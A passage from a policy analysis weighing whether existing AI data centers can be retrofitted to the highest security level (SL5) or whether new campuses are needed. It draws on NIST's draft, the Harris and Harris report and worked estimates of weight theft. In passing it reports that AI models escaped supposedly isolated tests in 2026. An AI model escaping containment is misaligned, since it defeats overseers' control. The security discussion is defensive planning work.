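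The draft also leaves out much of what a builder has to decide first. A separate NIST project covers the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, which account for most of the difference between a security-built campus and an ordinary one. Because the draft doesn't cover the building, an operator could follow all its recommendations and still work in one that leaks radio signals.

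The draft's four zones describe a connected data center, too. Its access zone lets outside users connect, whereas the SL5 Network would have no outside connection. The draft is therefore more useful for improving existing commercial sites than for planning an isolated one. The foundation's recommendations on checkpoints and management networks would fit into it well.

Companies don't have to follow the draft, but in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein says the government may write the final version into its contracts, as it did with SP 800-53. That could eventually restore some of what Biden's leases would have required. But by law, NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. The Action Plan's military and intelligence data centers may therefore need separate rules.

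NIST accepted comments on the July draft until September 25, 2026. Even the final version would only be a step toward detailed guidelines on the computing environment. The draft gave no date for the separate work on buildings, suppliers and staff. If the developers at Savannah River and Paducah build as quickly as the government wants, they may have to make decisions about all three before NIST publishes anything about them.

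## Can a retrofit reach the highest level? The cases compared by layer

Developers who are choosing sites now can't wait for NIST's guidance on buildings, suppliers and staff. IAPS warned that the AI data centers under construction are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. If that is right, most developers will soon own or rent sites that can't withstand such attacks, and they need to know whether they can retrofit them or must build new ones.

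### The case for starting again

Harris and Harris (2025) argue most forcefully for building new facilities instead of retrofitting old ones. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, examines a possible US government project to build AI far more capable than humans. They work at Gladstone AI, which studies the national security risks of AI, and over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers, and executives who design and build data centers.

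In November 2024, they also visited a working data center that housed AI clusters, with former soldiers and intelligence professionals who assessed how they would attack it. The group found its protection very uneven. For example, it would have been hard to photograph the data halls but easy to do something else that is redacted in the published text. Harris and Harris think this is typical, because operators usually protect what their customers' contracts specify and don't follow a shared set of best practices.

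They argue that the most capable states would make such a project a top-priority target, so it would need SL5. That level requires trusted components, shielded buildings and redesigned chips, which take years to obtain. By the time everyone agrees the protection is necessary, it will be too late to order them. They conclude that security "can't be bolted on later" and that the project needs a new data center with security designed in.

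An unnamed expert who often works with leading laboratories said that reaching even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment. He thought moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centers. Several other security experts agreed.

Readers can check very little of this. Harris and Harris name hardly any of their sources and black out many passages, including some that might explain their conclusions. They have good reasons, since the details could help an attacker. The published text doesn't describe a failed attempt to convert a data center to SL5, so the claim rests on expert judgment. TIME's headline, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, makes the evidence sound broader than it is, because Harris and Harris describe only one visit in any detail.

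Harris and Harris also make much of the case for retrofits. They want the government to fund quick trial versions of both new and converted data centers. The first trials could use a single accelerator, or eight with a simulated network, so that testers could attack the setup and engineers could fix it before anyone built a larger one. Harris and Harris expect some or all of these projects to fall short of the highest level.

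During the visit, the former soldiers found a physical weakness that is a good candidate for a retrofit. It could let an attacker close a $2 billion data center for six months or more. One former soldier said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

"Can't be bolted on later" is therefore partly a claim about time. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that developers can't retrofit the slowest items in their draft "on short notice". A developer that starts early may be able to add some of those items to an existing site, though which ones depends on the layer.

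### Walls, and the size of the room

The claim is strongest for buildings. Harris and Harris list standard defenses against eavesdropping on electronic signals: distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment, shielding, controlled zones around sensitive areas, fiber instead of copper cables, and air gaps. They conclude that existing facilities can't meet the appropriate TEMPEST standards. But an owner can replace copper cables or disconnect a network in almost any building, while moving the air ducts or wrapping a whole hall in a continuous shield is much harder once the hall is in use.

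Shielding one room is easier. Hospitals routinely build radio-shielded rooms for MRI scanners inside existing buildings, although those rooms cover a narrower range of frequencies than SL5 requires. If a rack holds 72 accelerators and takes up three square metres, including its share of the aisles, 10,000 accelerators need 139 racks and about 420 square metres. Builders could probably shield an area that size, equal to a basketball court, inside an existing data center. At the same density, the 220,000 accelerators of Colossus 1 would need about 9,200 square metres, and shielding that much space would mean rebuilding most of the site.

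A shielded room could therefore run a finished model and probably fine-tune it, but would be too small to train the next model at the largest scale. A room also may not be enough, because Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Their construction rules also depend on the threat. A developer that mainly fears theft of weights and keys could apply a different subset of the SCIF rules than a developer that also wants to stop sabotage and the theft of methods. An enclave where nobody discusses research might need to meet fewer of them than a campus where researchers work. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is working with leading laboratories on prototypes of mock SL5 data centers. The prototypes could show which kind of separation works.

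A laboratory can avoid most of the power and cooling problems of a retrofit by putting its enclave in a hall that already runs AI. Industry leaders told Bisnow that converting older data centers for AI is almost never viable, while Data Centre Review's *Is retrofit now the fastest route to AI capacity?* (2026) argued that a retrofit can dramatically shorten the wait. Both were discussing power and cooling, not security.

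A new building is better only if its owner controls the construction. The U.S. embassy in Moscow was new, but the United States still had to replace its top floors.

### Chips have the same gaps in old and new halls

In April 2025, Harris and Harris wrote that chip companies were finalising their accelerators for 2026 and beyond without addressing the weaknesses that a state could exploit. They expected secure accelerators to arrive too late unless the government offered unprecedented incentives. This is a serious problem for both existing sites and new campuses. If secure accelerators aren't on sale when a new campus opens, its owner has to fill the shielded halls with the same accelerators everyone else uses.

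Once a better chip goes on sale, the owner can install it in a new campus or an existing hall. Developers replace accelerators every few years anyway, so the owner of an existing hall won't have to wait long to install it. Google added its Titan security chip to its servers this way.

Harris and Harris aren't entirely consistent about hardware. They write in one passage that security features can't be retrofitted into it, but in another they call for "retrofittable secure computing add-ons". They also want a simple drop-in replacement for the management chips in servers, about 70 percent of which come from one Taiwanese company, ASPEED. Such parts could improve an old cluster considerably, but they couldn't give an accelerator control over its own memory, because its maker has to design that control into the silicon.

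### Networks, code and people

An owner can add an air gap to an existing site, as Microsoft did when it isolated GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on an overhauled supercomputer. With a new network, nobody has to hunt for forgotten connections. This is a real advantage, as shown by the AI models that got out of supposedly isolated tests in 2026. But an owner can get most of it in a retrofit by laying new cables inside the enclave and removing the old ones.

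Changing how researchers work is harder. They lose the internet, outside coding assistants and, inside the enclave, their notebooks, as they would on a new campus. Harris and Harris want companies, with government support, to develop tools that make high-security research more convenient. They think usable prototypes could be ready within 12 months. Retrofits and new campuses both need such tools, and a laboratory can test them in its existing offices long before a campus opens.

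A laboratory that moves to a new campus brings its code with it, including any unfixed security flaws. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out, and said that they went unaddressed for months after staff reported them. The account comes from one unnamed source, but if it is true, the company needed to fix its software, and a new building would not have helped.

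Moving gives managers a good opportunity to clean up, because they can keep each program out of the new site until someone has reviewed it. But they don't need a new building for that. Google got much the same benefit from BeyondCorp's separate network segment, and the HACMS helicopter's engineers got it by rebuilding in stages.

Vetting doesn't depend on the building either. Harris and Harris think the government's clearance process takes far too long and that good private companies could check people faster and better. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are enough against a state. They would let people start work during vetting if other controls make up for the risk, so a running laboratory could keep staff working while they are vetted.

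In June 2026, a presidential memorandum told the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect the most advanced models, the law and policy journal Just Security reported. The memorandum listed staff vetting as one possible form of help. Officials had also floated barring foreign employees from the leading models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. A senior researcher at one leading laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad. A ban would therefore hurt a laboratory badly wherever its computers were.

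The location affects who is willing to work there. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best researchers would accept a remote, closely watched site because they see their work as a calling, but Thiergart expects hardly any leading engineers to move to the desert. No AI company has tried such a site on a large scale, so both views remain guesswork. The question matters a great deal because a laboratory that loses its best people to competitors also loses what they know.

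Of the five layers, only the building clearly favours a new site. That alone makes SL5 very unlikely for a whole laboratory that stays where it is, because it would have to rebuild its offices and training halls. An enclave for a finished model has a better chance, if a separate room isolates it well enough and suitable chips become available. No one has demonstrated SL5 in either kind of retrofit or on a new campus. Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can make full use of frontier AI and also defend it against the most capable states.

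### One laboratory, three routes

A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 researchers and engineers, 200 of whom work directly with the weights of its best model. It rents two data halls and has reached SL2. In January 2027, it decides to aim for SL5 and considers three routes.

| | Harden in place | New enclave in an existing hall | New campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 6 to 12 months for SL3; at least 18 to 24 months for SL4 | 18 months | 36 months |
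| Basis | RAND for SL3; the expert consulted by Harris and Harris for SL4 | Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 | Assumed: 9 months of planning, 24 of construction, 3 of testing |
| Earliest date | SL3 between July 2027 and January 2028; SL4 from July 2028 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| Vetting (assumed) | 1,000 people over two years | 200 people in six months | 1,000 people during construction |
| Main weakness left | Building, chips and insights | Insights, and the next model during training | Any flaws in the code, chips and staff that came along |
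| Research capacity lost (assumed) | 5%, plus 150 engineers for three months | 10% | 26% |

The enclave's date is optimistic. Microsoft only had to run a finished model, and it isn't publicly known whether its site would meet SL5's shielding rules. The example assumes builders can shield the room within the same 18 months.

The 36-month figure for the campus is even less certain, because nobody has built one like it. Harris and Harris write that an ordinary data center can take well over a year. The campuses at Abilene and in Indiana took about 15 and 16 months from the start of work to first use. The example allows more time for the laboratory to inspect parts in the factory and watch the builders. It also assumes that the site already has power. Harris and Harris were told that large gas plants take five to seven years, or would take just over two if the government removed the obstacles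 to permits and supplies.

Chips could delay all three routes. If we also assume that a chip maker needs three years to deliver the missing features, accelerators requested in January 2027 would arrive in January 2030. The campus could open with them, but the enclave would have to manage without them for its first 18 months. A campus that opened a year earlier would also lack them for its first year.

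The losses in research capacity are guesses too. The enclave costs the 200 people who work with the weights half of their output, which is 10 percent of the laboratory's total. On the campus, those 200 lose the same half, and the other 800 lose a fifth because they have no internet access and can't work from home. The total is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26 percent.

By the end of 2030, the laboratory would have lost roughly three months of work under any of the three routes. With the campus, however, that entire loss would fall in a single year, and the laboratory would go on losing about three months every year. Any real figures from Anthropic's isolated prototype would improve this kind of estimate more than anything else.

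### What a state could steal in the meantime

A laboratory that chooses only the campus gets the best protection from 2030 but no new protection in the three years before that. An example with invented numbers shows how the dates and the levels of protection interact. In this example, a capable state has a 20 percent chance each year of copying the best model's weights from the cluster as it is today. A year of hardening lowers that chance to 12 percent, the enclave lowers it to 8 percent and the campus to 3 percent. The enclave's figure is fairly high because the next model has to be trained outside it.

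| What the laboratory does | Chance of at least one theft by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% |
| New campus only | 50% |
| Hardening only | 45% |
| New enclave only | 42% |
| Hardening, then the campus | 40% |
| Hardening, then the enclave, then the campus | 36% |

The campus is by far the safest site in the table, but building it and doing nothing else is the worst of the five active choices. That choice doesn't overtake hardening alone until late 2031, after which its lead grows every year.

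The result depends heavily on how much hardening achieves, which RAND's experts disagreed about. If it lowered the yearly chance of theft only from 20 percent to 18 percent, hardening alone would leave a 56 percent chance of theft by the end of 2030, and the campus alone would be better.

The changeover also brings risks that a yearly average does not show. Contractors who build an enclave in a working data center spend months near machines that hold the weights. The laboratory could empty the neighbouring racks first, but it would lose their computing capacity during the work. Old checkpoints outside the enclave stay exposed until staff find and delete them.

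A laboratory that moves to a campus has to run both sites for a while, with code and data passing between them. Harris and Harris quote a former defense official who thinks Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading laboratories, though they offer no public proof. A laboratory that takes this possibility seriously has to treat everything it brings from the old site as suspect, which will slow the move considerably.

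### If automated research arrives first

Thiergart and colleagues cite two forecasts that fall well before the campus opens. OpenAI expected to have automated AI researchers by 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one to two years away from autonomously building its successor. Both companies have commercial reasons to sound confident, and such forecasts can easily slip. But a laboratory that believes its own forecast should plan its security around that date.

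Suppose automated research arrives in January 2028. The laboratory's most valuable model would then run for two years before the campus was ready. If the laboratory had chosen only the campus, the model would spend those two years in halls with 2027's protections. If the laboratory had started hardening in January 2027, the model would have SL3 controls from the beginning and perhaps an enclave from July 2028. Neither would reach SL5, but they would be the only protection in place during the years when theft could do the most damage.

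Harris and Harris accept this. They write that if the government recognises the need for a superintelligence project late, it will have "no choice but to urgently retrofit key facilities". They want national security agencies closely involved in that work, because someone who knows the real threats should decide which protections to give up for speed.

The laboratory could withhold its best model until the campus opens, but few companies would do that for two years while competitors used theirs. It could also send finished models to a small inference site of the kind RAND and Nevo propose. That would protect a copy that answers questions, but the copy doing research would stay in the old halls.

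If automated research comes in 2032 instead, the campus will have been open for two years and the case for building it looks excellent. Hardening will have protected only less valuable models that are probably out of date by then. In January 2027, a laboratory doesn't know which will happen, so it has good reason to start both projects.

Existing halls also need protection after the campus opens. Harris and Harris point out that an attacker who can't steal from a secure data center could disable it instead. The developer would then have to stop work or return to a less secure site, where theft is easier. A hardened old hall would be the obvious choice. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers that Brookings describes show that a state may be willing to attack such buildings.

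### Could hardening delay the campus?

The best objection to doing both is that hardening and the campus compete for the same people. Both the hardening and the planning of what will run on the campus need security engineers who know the laboratory's code. Anthropic has already faced this choice and postponed its work on extreme security by four and a half months in favour of general hardening. Hardening could also make managers complacent, because a campus costing billions may look less urgent once they have an SL3 certificate.

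The invented figures give a rough idea of how much delay would be acceptable. Let *h*₀ be the yearly chance of theft today, *h*₁ the chance after hardening and *h*₂ the chance on the campus. If the campus would otherwise open after *T* years and hardening takes one year, the benefit of hardening disappears once it delays the campus by

*d* = (*T* − 1) × ln[(1 − *h*₁) / (1 − *h*₀)] / ln[(1 − *h*₂) / (1 − *h*₁)] years.

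With *T* = 3 and chances of 20, 12 and 3 percent, *d* is almost two years, so hardening is clearly worthwhile even if it slows the campus somewhat. If hardening lowers the chance only to 18 percent, *d* falls to about three and a half months, which is less than Anthropic's postponement. A laboratory that expects hardening to help so little against a state should protect the campus schedule first.

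The laboratory can reduce the conflict by choosing work that will carry over to the campus. Simpler code, vetted staff, a tested gateway for outgoing data and researchers who are used to working offline will be useful there. The laboratory can also move shielded racks to a new building if it plans for that when it buys them, but it will have to leave behind any shielding built into the walls of a rented hall.
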